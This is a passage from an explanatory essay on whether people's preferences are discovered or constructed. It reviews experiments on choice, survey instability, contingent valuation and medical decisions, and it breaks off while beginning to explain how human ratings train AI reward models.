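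The direction of the revisions is therefore more informative than their number. A researcher could ask the same person to reconsider her two answers on two occasions some months apart, reversing the order in which she sees them the second time. If she had a latent preference and reconsidering revealed it, she should usually end with the same pair of choices. If she always changed whichever answer she saw last, she would only be making her answers consistent with each other.

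### Learning tastes by trying things

People seem to discover some of their tastes through experience. An economist who co-wrote *Preference Discovery* had assumed she would dislike celeriac, but she liked it when she tried it. To study how people would behave if they had to discover all their tastes this way, Delaney and colleagues gave 646 online participants a set of artificial tastes to learn.

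In each round, participants spent a small budget on bread and whichever fictional fruits were available. Bread was always worth 65 points, which the experimenters converted into money. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough guess until they had bought one. If a fruit is worth 75 and the guess is 55, a participant who trusts the guess will buy bread and miss out on 10 points each time without finding out. If the fruit is worth 55 and the guess is 75, she will buy it once, see its true value and go back to bread. Participants therefore correct the guesses that are too high but keep many of those that are too low.

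Participants behaved much like this. They switched between goods mostly in the early rounds and tried fewer new fruits later. Their losses from untried fruits shrank but did not disappear, and on average they came to underestimate the fruits. Someone whose choices have become stable may therefore just have stopped trying things. A companion paper, also called *Preference Discovery*, develops a formal model in which people's choices eventually look as if they come from stable preferences. Because the experimenters supplied the values, the experiment cannot show that people have tastes of this kind outside it, but it does show that stable choices would be poor evidence that people had found such tastes.

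Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely approached the same question from the view that preferences are constructed. In experiments published in 1999, they studied how people new to a domain come to have stable preferences, and found that making choices, especially effortful ones, helped preferences to settle. If the accountant agonises over these two offers, she may be surer of herself when the next one arrives. She may have learned through the effort how much she hates driving, or she may remember her earlier decision and stick to it.

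### Why convergence is not enough

Suppose a seller closes half the distance between her asking price and some target in every round. If she is discovering her own value, v, the target is v. If the market is shaping her valuation, the target is the last price, p, as in a simple model that Tufano describes:

Discovery: next asking price = current asking price + ½ × (v − current asking price)

Shaping: next asking price = current asking price + ½ × (p − current asking price)

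She starts by asking for £10. If her value and the market price are both £4, under both rules she then asks for £7, £5.50, £4.75 and eventually very close to £4. Nobody could tell from her asking prices which rule she was following. To find out, an experimenter has to put her in a market with a different price, such as £6. If she is discovering her value, her asking prices will fall as before, but if she is following the market price, they will fall to £8, £7 and then £6.50.

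People who start with different valuations, see different prices and still reach the same value provide better evidence of discovery. But they could also agree because they have learned the same rule. If practice teaches everyone to work out the average payoff of a bet, they will all price the long shot in the six-round auctions at £3.42, whatever they first asked for it and even if they had no prior preference about it. Failure to converge is also ambiguous, because people may have a preference but stop looking before they find it, like the participants who never tried the best fruit.

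## Long-run evidence that some preferences are stable

Most of the experiments on practice took an afternoon or less, which may be too little time to discover a lasting preference. Some people hate coriander or love the sea for decades, and a theory that preferences are constructed has to explain this. In 2008 Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher whose experiments had helped establish the construction view, argued that he and his colleagues had generalised too far from unusual laboratory tasks.

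### The medium pillow

Simonson thinks people find it hard to judge how good something is in absolute terms, so they rely on whatever comparisons are available. An experimenter who controls the comparisons can therefore shift their choices a lot. In his example, a shopper choosing between soft, medium and firm pillows may take the medium one just because it is in the middle. If the shop sold medium, firm and extra firm, she might choose the firm one for the same reason. But once she lies down on a pillow, she either finds it comfortable or doesn't, and the other options hardly matter. Simonson liked one pillow immediately and treated this as a sign of a preference he already had.

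He calls a lasting disposition of this kind an inherent preference. It does not depend on the context in which someone chooses, it may lie dormant for years, and it can concern things that do not exist yet. On this view, some people were ready to like the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive controller before anyone had built one.

The criticism applies to the job experiments, where students only read about the offers. It applies less well to the experiments with unpleasant sounds, because the starting number changed the prices people gave even after they had heard the sound. Their ranking of the sound among other annoyances was steadier, which is closer to what Simonson would expect.

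Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agree with much of this but speak instead of dispositions towards broad qualities such as comfort, speed or sweetness. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet foods, and will show it by preferring chocolate to broccoli on first tasting them. They also point out that many demonstrations of construction presuppose inherent preferences. Suppose another software firm offers the accountant the same terms as the first, but $2,000 less. Experiments with such decoys suggest that the first firm's offer will now look better to her, which can happen only if she already prefers more money to less.

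A formula that Tversky and Simonson published in 1993 has room for both kinds of preference:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the value of option x to the person in any context, g(x, S) is what the set of options S adds to it, and θ is the weight of context. In version 1 of the accountant's weights, the county scored 6.6 and the firm 6.0. If the decoy makes g equal to 1 for the firm and 0 for the county, she switches to the firm when θ is above 0.6. If the county had been ahead by 3 points, θ would have to be above 3. Context could therefore change a person's choice when two options score close together but leave it the same when one is far ahead.

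However, the formula assumes that v exists, and Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently hard to test whether an inherent preference lay behind a given choice. Simonson could also have liked the pillow because of something in the shop that he did not notice.

James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, who had done much to develop the construction view, replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that the term "inherent" is unclear, that construction is compatible with stable preferences, and that context can affect people's experience of a thing as well as their predictions about it. The last point is the most serious for Simonson, because he relies on experience to reveal what people like. In a study published the same year, Hilke Plassmann and colleagues found that people enjoyed the same wine more when they thought it cost $90 than when they thought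 it cost $10.

### Asking the same people again

Retest studies put the same questions to the same people weeks or years apart and correlate the answers. A high correlation means that people stay in roughly the same order, with the most cautious still the most cautious, but they may still make different choices than before. If three people would pay $10, $20 and $30 for a concert ticket one year and $5, $15 and $25 the next, the correlation is 1, but the second person would have bought an $18 ticket the first year and refused it the next.

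Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin and retested 109 of them after six months. Participants described themselves, reported how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things, and completed laboratory tasks, such as pumping up a virtual balloon that might burst. The table compares their results with those of two reviews. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) covers how far people discount delayed or uncertain rewards. The other review is *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015).

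| What people answered | Time between tests | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of their own risk-taking | 6 months | 0.68 | Frey and colleagues |
| Frequency of risky activities | 6 months | 0.65 | Frey and colleagues |
| Laboratory risk tasks | 6 months | 0.46 | Frey and colleagues |
| Discounting tasks | Varied | 0.67 | Gelino and colleagues |
| Risk experiments with at least 100 people | 3 weeks to several years | 0.13 to 0.55 | Chuang and Schechter |
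| Time experiments with at least 100 people | 1 week to 2 years | 0.09 to 0.68 | Chuang and Schechter |
| A game about contributing to a public good | 6 years | 0.12 to 0.28 | Chuang and Schechter |

Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures had in common, and its retest correlation was 0.85. The factor reflected self-descriptions and risky activities but almost nothing from the laboratory tasks. On average, those tasks correlated only 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the self-descriptions.

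Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found a wider gap in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined data from a much larger sample of 579,114 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for activities and 0.25 for laboratory tasks. Reliability was 0.91 for smoking, though this may reflect addiction more than preference.

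This is a problem for economists who trust choices over words. Frey and colleagues suggest that people describing their own attitude to risk recall similar, typical episodes from their lives each time, whereas each laboratory task has its own cues and may lead people to construct a different preference. Flattering self-images probably don't fully explain this consistency. In research on impulsivity, people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks.

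Confusion is another reason answers to experiments vary. Chuang and Schechter followed households in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. Answers to survey questions about trust were quite stable, but choices between gambles in 2007 had almost no correlation with choices in 2009. In 2009, 27% of people preferred a certain 50,000 guaraníes to an equal chance of 50,000 or 100,000, even after a second explanation. If as many others picked the better option by luck, about half of the participants had not understood the choice. But leaving out those who chose the worse option did not raise the correlation, and illness, theft and lost income did not explain the changes either.

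Results on generosity and cooperation are mixed. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports stable cooperation across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. But *Variability in repeated economic games* describes a review by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez that found a correlation of only 0.14 between behaviour in economic games and social behaviour outside the laboratory. The way someone plays these games can therefore be stable but predict little about how she treats people in daily life.

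### Correcting for error

A low correlation may mean only that the measurements are poor. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, replicated three classic experiments with Caltech students and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for such error. The standard correction for a correlation is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

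Take the average correlation of 0.06 between self-descriptions and laboratory tasks, and use the six-month retest correlations as reliabilities:

0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46) = 0.06 / 0.56 = 0.11

So measurement error does not explain why self-reports and laboratory gambles disagree. Even without it, people who call themselves risk-takers would hardly gamble more than others in the laboratory. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately and the gap remained, although they warn that the correction can greatly inflate correlations between unreliable measures.

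Measurement error may explain much of the apparent change over time. Suppose people's results on a laboratory task correlate at 0.60 when they repeat it the same afternoon and at 0.46 when they repeat it six months later. Corrected for measurement error, the six-month correlation is 0.46 / √(0.60 × 0.60), or 0.77, because most of the inconsistency was already present on the first afternoon.

If people's preferences drift, the correlation between two tests should keep falling as the time between them grows, whereas random error lowers it equally after a week or ten years. Bagaïni and colleagues found that correlations fell less with time for laboratory tasks than for self-descriptions. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 for delayed rewards across three sessions, with no sign that they were lower for sessions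 further apart. But Gelino and colleagues found that discounting was most reliable when the retest came within a month, so some real change does seem to occur.

But "error" here includes more than careless mistakes. If the accountant builds a new answer each time from whatever reasons come to mind, her answers will also vary at random, and that variation need not grow over the years. The correction would remove it along with the mistakes, leaving a stable average that she may never have held as a preference.

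A stable answer is no easier to interpret. Even if she has forgotten what she said last time, she may still have the same commute and the same bills. She may also have a stable way of constructing answers, as people in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment seemed to have when pricing long shots. Constructed preferences can also last. Although the shifts in the job experiments had mostly faded within a week, *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* notes reports of effects that lasted for years. In one, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations and found that the choices still affected how they rated the destinations two and a half to three years later.

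### What twins share

If people are born with some of their inherent preferences, relatives should share them. Identical twins have virtually the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that differ between people. Researchers use the contrast to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. The simplest formula is

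heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

In 2009 David Cesarini and colleagues estimated the heritability of both risk-taking and giving among Swedish twins at about 20%, the figure that correlations of 0.30 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins would give. Estimates for some foods are higher. In 2014 Alison Fildes and colleagues used parents' reports on about 1,300 pairs of three-year-old twins and estimated heritability at 54% for liking vegetables and 29% for liking snacks, where the shared home mattered more.

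Simonson tried the method himself in 2011, with Aner Sela. They found signs of heritability in people's liking for chocolate, mustard and jazz, but also in their tendency to pick a compromise option. The last result complicates his case because picking the middle option is a textbook example of constructing a preference, so people can apparently inherit a way of constructing preferences.

Heritability describes differences across a population, so a figure of 20% does not mean that a fifth of the accountant's ranking came from her parents. She cannot have inherited a ranking of two jobs that were first advertised last month. At most she inherited some caution, which makes a permanent post more attractive. The method also assumes that families treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the preference. If that is wrong, the estimate is too high, whereas measurement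 error makes it too low. If the answers have a reliability of 0.5, a heritability of 20% in them would mean 40% in whatever they reliably measure. A preference with low heritability can still be stable. Genes have almost no effect on whether someone's first language is Swedish or Thai, but a first language is among the most stable things about a person.

### Brain activity before a choice

None of these methods can show that someone ranked two particular things before anyone asked. Brain imaging comes closer, because researchers can record activity before people know they will have to choose.

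In 2010 Anita Tusche, Stefan Bode and John-Dylan Haynes showed pictures of cars to people in a brain scanner. One group rated how attractive the cars were. The other did a distracting task while the cars appeared in the background. The researchers asked people only afterwards whether they would buy each car. Activity in two regions, the insula and the medial prefrontal cortex, predicted the answers correctly about three times in four, where chance would be one in two. The predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

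Ifat Levy and colleagues (2011) scanned people who were simply looking at goods such as books and DVDs, then used their brain activity to predict their later choices between pairs of those goods outside the scanner. The predictions were right about 83% of the time for the pairs that differed most in brain activity, but nearer to 50% for closer pairs. Alec Smith and colleagues (2014) predicted choices between snacks and were right around 60% of the time.

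These results are good evidence that people evaluate things without being asked to choose. But seeing a car may be enough to start the evaluation, and the recordings were made shortly before the choices, so they cannot show that anyone had ranked the cars before entering the scanner. The accuracy is also modest for such an expensive method, since people's own ratings usually predict their choices better. Finally, the goods were easy to take in at a glance, and predicting whether someone will want a DVD does not show that her brain contains a rate of exchange between salary and job security.

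### Where answers last

The evidence for lasting preferences is strongest for food and other familiar goods. Jean Skinner and colleagues followed 70 children from the age of two or three until eight, and the number of foods a child liked at four was the best predictor of the number at eight. Even impatience for food seems fairly steady. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reports strong reliability across sessions a week or more apart. People have also had many chances to find out what they like among familiar things, and Plott expects consistent preferences under that condition.

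Broad traits such as a general willingness to take risks are about as stable, at least when people describe themselves, but they are less closely linked to particular choices. In *Measuring time and risk preferences*, Wölbert and Riedl found that laboratory choices about risk and delay were highly reliable, more so than in most studies. These choices correlated well with people's financial decisions but were largely unrelated to decisions in other important parts of life.

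Stability is lowest in unfamiliar tasks that set one attribute against another. Among the laboratory tasks that Bagaïni and colleagues compared, reliability was only 0.33 for investment and 0.21 for insurance. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say that most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to a domain. The retest evidence fits this position, but researchers have mostly studied food with ratings, traits with questionnaires and conflicting attributes with gambles, so part of the difference in stability between domains may come from the methods used.

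The accountant will probably still be cautious and prefer tea to coffee at 50. Knowing both things might not have helped her friend predict which job she would take, since a cautious person might also worry about living on $60,000.

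## Surveys on public goods and decisions about medical treatment

Unlike the accountant, who can expect to find out what one of the jobs is like, a voter who tells an interviewer that the government should run the power companies will probably never learn how that would have turned out. Most patients who fill in a form about ventilators have never been on one. Such questions have nearly all the features that make a domain complex, yet governments, courts and hospitals act on the answers.

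### Political answers that change

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

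Gradual changes of mind do not explain this. If each person had a 35% chance of switching sides between interviews two years apart, 65% would be on their original side after two years, but only 54.5% after four (0.65² + 0.35²). Converse instead found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did.

Converse proposed that some people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random each time they are asked. If 30% have fixed opinions, and half of the other 70% happen to repeat their answer, 65% will give the same answer in two interviews, however far apart the interviews are. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse thought fewer than 20% of the public had a real opinion on that question,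 and he called the other people's answers "non-attitudes".

The same figures could come from a public in which everyone has an opinion. If each person leans one way and gives that answer 77.4% of the time, 65% will again give the same answer in any two interviews (0.774² + 0.226²). Both accounts also predict that 47.5% will take the same side in all three interviews. Their predictions would differ slightly with a fourth interview: 39% would always take the same side under Converse's model and 36% under the other.

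People could also answer inconsistently because they have too many opinions. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that most people carry around reasons for both sides of an issue, called considerations. When an interviewer asks a question, people average whichever considerations come to mind, and those they have thought about recently come to mind more easily. One teacher told interviewers in May that the country needed to spend much more on public services because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted to cut spending because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

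Suppose the accountant has three reasons in memory for keeping public services as they are and two for cutting them. If she recalls one reason at random and answers accordingly, she will favour keeping them 60% of the time and give matching answers in two interviews only 52% of the time. If she recalls three of the five and goes with the majority, those figures rise to 70% and 58%. If she recalls all five, she always gives the same answer. When she recalls only one, her answers across interviews would be almost as inconsistent as coin tosses, although she has thought about the issue and leans one way.

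Zaller and Feldman checked whether people are this divided using a 1987 survey that asked people what had gone through their minds. When interviewers asked just after people had answered, between 36% and 48% showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue. The share rose to about 75% when interviewers made people stop and think before answering.

This account also explains why the order and wording of questions matter. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. *How you word a poll question can have a large impact on results* (Morris, 2026) reports a poll in which 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, but only 45% supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people. Some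 of that gap may reflect reasonable inference, since a path suggests conditions to meet and an amnesty doesn't. Zaller later judged the core of his model sound but thought it understated the force of opinions that people hold but may be unable to express in a survey.

### Are the questions to blame?

In 1975 Christopher Achen argued that people's opinions were stable and that vague questions made their answers vary. Someone who finds it hard to match a question to what she thinks may answer it differently each time without changing her mind. One remedy is to average a person's answers to several questions on the same subject. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, did this with four economic questions from a survey that interviewed the same people in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two years was 0.43 for a single question and 0.61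 for the average of all four.

However, averaging removes all kinds of random variation, including variation from recalling different considerations. Freeder and his coauthors therefore looked for people whose answers stayed unstable even after averaging. The correlation was 0.88 among people who correctly placed the presidential candidates relative to each other on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. They conclude that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

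Vague wording may confuse people who don't follow politics more than those who do, so part of that difference could still be measurement error. People who know their party's position can also give stable answers by repeating it each time, without having a view about the policy. *Static stability and evolving constraint*, however, reports surprisingly stable preferences in many policy areas, among less sophisticated citizens as well as others. It uses panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and a different statistical correction.

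Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested whether the wording of questions affects how often people change their answers. They asked the same question twice in one survey, with several similar questions in between, so that people had little chance to learn anything new. In an earlier study with this design, none of 9,472 people mentioned seeing a question twice. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer to a question with two options. Fixing known faults in four questions from a major election study made no clear difference to how often people changed their answers.

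Jenke and King attribute much of the remaining inconsistency to randomness in human decisions. In one test, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and that nothing else was known about either candidate. People then voted for four offices. Anyone trying to make the best choice each time should have picked A for all four, but 45% did not. Some may have split their votes to hedge. If Jenke and King are right, though, even people with a preference will sometimes answer against it, so the share of people who contradict themselves is much larger than the share who have no opinion.

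### Paying for birds and clean air

Marshes and clean rivers have no market price, so economists who want to put a monetary value on them often use contingent valuation. A survey describes an improvement and asks people what they would pay for it, for example through a tax. Robert Davis used the method in 1963 to value hunting in the Maine woods. The method became much more controversial after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when survey answers could affect how much a company owed in damages.

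The best-known evidence against the method concerns birds. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. The number of birds that the nets would save each year varied between groups:

| Birds saved each year | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
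| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average amount people said they would pay by only 10%. Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a price on their feelings about that image. Defenders of contingent valuation point out that the three versions of the survey also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. Someone who cares about the survival of the species might reasonably see little difference between these percentages. That could explain why the values did not rise a hundredfold, but it explains less convincingly why they barely rose.

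Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found a related problem in 1992. They asked some people what they would pay for a broad set of environmental services, then how much of that sum was for disaster preparedness, and then how much of the second sum was for rescue equipment and staff. They asked others only about the equipment and staff. The two groups' values for the equipment and staff differed by a factor of 8 to 16, depending on the measure.

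People may rank a public good differently depending on whether they choose it or price it. Julie Irwin and colleagues (1993) asked people to choose between better air quality and a better computer, and also to say how much money each improvement was worth to them. According to Slovic, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had expected this because of the prominence effect. People can easily give a noble reason for choosing clean air, while computers have familiar prices that they can use as a guide. A government consulting these people would reach opposite decisions depending on whether it held a vote or compared stated values.

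### The defence of contingent valuation

Some economists reply that people behave just as oddly when they spend real money. In a survey about water flows in the Grand Canyon, the estimated value of an improvement was $91 when people said yes or no to a given amount, but $32 when they named their own amount. Patricia Champ and Richard Bishop found a similar gap in actual donations for wind power in 2006. They averaged $86 when people accepted or refused a set amount, and $36 when people picked an amount from a list.

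People's valuations can fail a test that critics use against contingent valuation, even when the good is a meal. If someone's values are consistent, what she would pay for a coffee, plus what she would pay for a doughnut once she has the coffee, should equal what she would pay for both together. In 1997, Ian Bateman and colleagues ran this test with parts of a restaurant meal, using a procedure that rewarded honest answers. In three of four tests, the separate amounts did not add up to the amount for both.

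This is a good reply to the charge that surveys are uniquely unreliable, but it does not support the view that surveys reveal preferences people already had. If donors give more than twice as much under one format as under another, their donations are also doubtful evidence that they place a fixed value on wind power.

The other defence is that good surveys pass reasonable tests. In 1997 Richard Carson reviewed 35 studies that checked whether people would pay more for a larger improvement, and 31 found that they would. He and his colleagues had also collected 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to visit a lake. On average the survey values were about 89% of the inferred ones. Surveys do worse when compared with actual payments. In a 2005 review of 28 studies, James Murphy and colleagues found that survey values were typically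 about 1.35 times as high as actual payments, and sometimes several times higher.

Checking whether people will pay more for a larger amount is a fairly weak test. The students who put a price on unpleasant sounds would have passed it, although an irrelevant number had influenced all their prices. The coffee-and-doughnut test is stricter, because the amounts have to add up. In the two contingent valuation studies that have tested this properly, the amounts added up when researchers divided the good into two parts, but not when they divided it into three or four.

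### What survey designers now recommend

In 1992 the US government asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation was reliable enough for court. The panel reported in January 1993 that the method could be a starting point if surveys met strict conditions. Surveys should ask people to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, remind them that the money would come out of their other spending, and let them decline to vote. The results should also show that people would pay more for a larger improvement.

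Robert Johnston and colleagues published 23 updated recommendations in 2017. They advise researchers to test the wording in interviews and focus groups, describe clearly what would happen with and without the programme, and use a payment that people would have to make. People should also have reason to believe that their answers could affect the decision, since otherwise they have little incentive to answer carefully. They also advise researchers to test whether the results are valid and report what they find. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* (2026), Jenke and King recommend a simpler step for surveys in general, asking the most important question twice to see how many people change their answer.

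Practice might help too, if Plott is right that people discover their preferences through experience. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, consider whether the anomalies in contingent valuation are errors that would disappear with experience. But people don't get to buy a public good such as a marsh repeatedly and live with the result each time. A survey can let them practise answering, which may teach them how the questions work but not how much they value the marsh.

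### Architects instead of archaeologists

Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic drew a more radical conclusion in 1993. They argued that if people form these values while answering, surveyors should help build them, as architects would, instead of trying to dig them up like archaeologists. They recommended multi-attribute utility theory, which divides a decision into features, has people judge each one separately, and combines the judgments into a weighted sum. Economists use the same sum to describe preferences, but here people work out the weights deliberately and can revise them.

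Suppose the accountant joins a panel that is advising the county on restoring a marsh. The figures are invented:

| Plan | Homes protected from floods | Breeding pairs of birds | Yearly cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 100 | $0 |
| Small | 40 | 300 | $20 |
| Large | 50 | 500 | $50 |

1. The panel agrees on what matters, and engineers and biologists estimate what each plan would achieve.
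2. The accountant scores each feature from 0% for the worst level in the table to 100% for the best. She decides that equal steps are equally valuable, so the small plan gets 80% for homes, 50% for birds and 60% for cost.
3. She compares the full ranges. Protecting 50 homes instead of none matters most to her, so she gives it 100 points. She gives 60 points to having 500 pairs of birds instead of 100, and 40 to saving $50 a year.
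4. She multiplies and adds. The small plan gets 80 + 30 + 24 = 134 points, the large one gets 100 + 60 + 0 = 160, and no change gets 40.
5. She converts points into money. If $50 is worth 40 points, each point is worth $1.25, so the benefits of the large plan, at 160 points, are worth $200 a year to her.
6. She checks whether she believes the result. She is sure that she wouldn't pay $200 a year for a marsh, so she reconsiders and decides that saving $50 matters as much as protecting the homes. Cost now gets 100 points.

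With the new weights, the small plan scores 170 points and the large plan 160. Each point is now worth 50 cents, so she values the benefits of the large plan at $80 and those of the small one at $55.

An ordinary survey would have recorded one number and perhaps missed the problem. Here the panel, and anyone who disagrees with her, can see why she changed her mind. But her value for the same plan fell from $200 to $80 during the procedure, and she could have reacted differently in the last step. She might have accepted the $200, or kept the weight on cost and decided that she had exaggerated how much she cared about birds. How the panel divides the features can also affect the result. Martin Weber and colleagues found in 1988 that people give a feature more total weight when it is split into parts, for example if the panel listed ducks and wading birds separately.

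Slovic cites Philippe Delquié's view that the truth in such an analysis lies in the process rather than the outcome. This is a reasonable standard for a single panel, but it helps less if two careful panels reach different values, because neither can claim to have found the value that people held before. A panel that has spent two days on marshes is also no longer typical of the public. It can tell the county what people might conclude after much thought, which may be more useful than their first reaction but doesn't measure current opinion.

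### Wishes about the end of life

Patients often have to answer questions about situations they can hardly imagine. In an advance directive, for example, a person records what treatment she would want if she became too ill to decide. Doctors may read it years later, so it is useful only if her wishes last.

People's wishes about medical treatment often stay the same over time. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found 24 studies that reported how many wishes were stable, and in 17 of them the share was more than 70%. Seriously ill people changed their minds less than older people who were not seriously ill, and wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one. On a yes-or-no question, though, 70% agreement would also result if 40% of people had fixed wishes and the rest answered by tossing a coin each time.

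Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) tested how easily a form can affect patients' wishes about end-of-life care. They randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three advance directives. One had the box for comfort-oriented care already ticked, one had the box for extending life ticked, and one had no box ticked. Patients could change the ticked box.

| Box already ticked | Patients who chose comfort-oriented care |
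|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% |
| None | 61% |
| Extending life | 43% |

If the groups were alike and nobody chose an option just to defy the form, 43% of these patients would have chosen comfort whichever box was ticked, 23% would not have chosen it in either case, and 34% would have gone along with the ticked box. These estimates are rough because each group had only about 44 patients, but they suggest that many patients had a preference firm enough that a ticked box would not change their choice, and that a large minority did not.

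A patient might take the ticked box as medical advice, in which case following it could be sensible. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether defaults work only because people don't notice them. They told people filling in a hypothetical advance directive about its default, either before they answered or afterwards with a chance to revise. The default still affected their choices. Failure to notice the default therefore doesn't fully explain its effect, though some people may have been glad to have a suggestion.

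### What decision aids improve

Hospitals also try to help patients choose while they are well enough to decide. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options and their benefits and harms, and usually encourages patients to think about which of these matter most to them. For a man with early prostate cancer, it might compare surgery with regular monitoring and ask how he feels about the risk of incontinence.

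The 2024 update of the Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues covers 209 trials of decision aids, with 107,698 people and 71 decisions. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge by about 12 points out of 100. Patients who used them were 94% more likely to have an accurate idea of the risks and 75% more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their stated values. The review found no clear difference in how much patients later regretted the decision.

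The gains in knowledge are good evidence that decision aids help, whether patients discover their preferences or construct them. The result about values is harder to interpret. A patient whose choice matches her values may have used them to choose, or she may have begun to favour surgery and then rated its advantages as more important, as students did with the job offers. A decision aid that encouraged either process would score well. To distinguish the two processes, researchers would need to record patients' values before they learned about the options, and again some weeks after the decision.

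### Informed consent

The way treatment results are described can influence which treatment a patient chooses. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people, including doctors, to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of living five years, but 10 patients in 100 died during or soon after the operation. Among people told how many patients survived, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those given the same results as numbers of deaths.

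The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued in 1991 that such findings undermine the usual case for informed consent. As Slovic explains the argument, medicine had moved from patients handing decisions over to the doctor to shared decision-making, in which the doctor provides information and advice and the patient has the main responsibility for choosing. This is supposed to respect the patient's autonomy and protect the doctor from the charge of imposing an unwanted treatment. But both benefits depend on the doctor being able to inform the patient without shaping what she wants. If she forms her preference from the doctor's description of the options, the doctor has helped create the preference that is supposed to justify the treatment.

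MacLean's argument is strongest when the patient arrives without a view. It is weaker for a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions all her adult life, or for the patients who crossed out the ticked box. It also does not show that doctors could do without consent. A patient who agrees to an operation permits something that would otherwise be an assault, and her permission counts even if she made up her mind a minute ago. On Moran's view of deliberation, she is settling what to want, and she is entitled to do so. But the argument does cast doubt on the idea that a signature proves the doctor had no influence on the decision.

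MacLean offers no simple rules, but thinks doctors should help patients form preferences consciously, without dominating them, and that this takes more conversation than usual. Slovic suggests that doctor and patient weigh different reasons and work out a justification for the choice, which might make a bad outcome easier to accept. The review of decision aids found no clear evidence that they reduce regret, and the students who explained their taste in posters were less satisfied afterwards. A doctor should therefore be careful not to treat the reason that is easiest to state as the most important.

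A doctor could tell a patient choosing between surgery and radiation both how many people survive each treatment and how many die. If she still prefers surgery after hearing both figures, the wording probably did not decide her choice. If she wavers, the doctor can tell her that many people do, ask what she most wants to be able to do in the coming year, and return to the question a few days later if the illness allows. Not saying which treatment seems better would not make the doctor neutral, because one treatment still has to be listed first. If the doctor openly recommends a treatment and gives reasons, the patient can at least challenge them.

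Some choices can also stay open for a while. If a patient cannot say whether she would want to stay on a ventilator, she and her doctor can agree to try it for several days and set a date to reconsider. If she is awake by then, she will know something about being on a ventilator that she could not have learned from a form. If she isn't, her family and doctors will have to decide from what she said before, so it is worth recording how sure she was as well as which box she ticked.

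## Human ratings used to train AI systems

The human ratings used to train a chatbot affect how it answers everyone who uses it. But companies seldom ask the same person to rate the same response twice, so they usually can't check whether that person's ratings are stable.

### From clicks to a reward score

RLHF usually has three steps. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each response a score, to predict the raters' picks. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

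The usual formula for the scores, known as Bradley–Terry, is the logistic formula of random utility written in terms of odds:

ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = r(A) − r(B)

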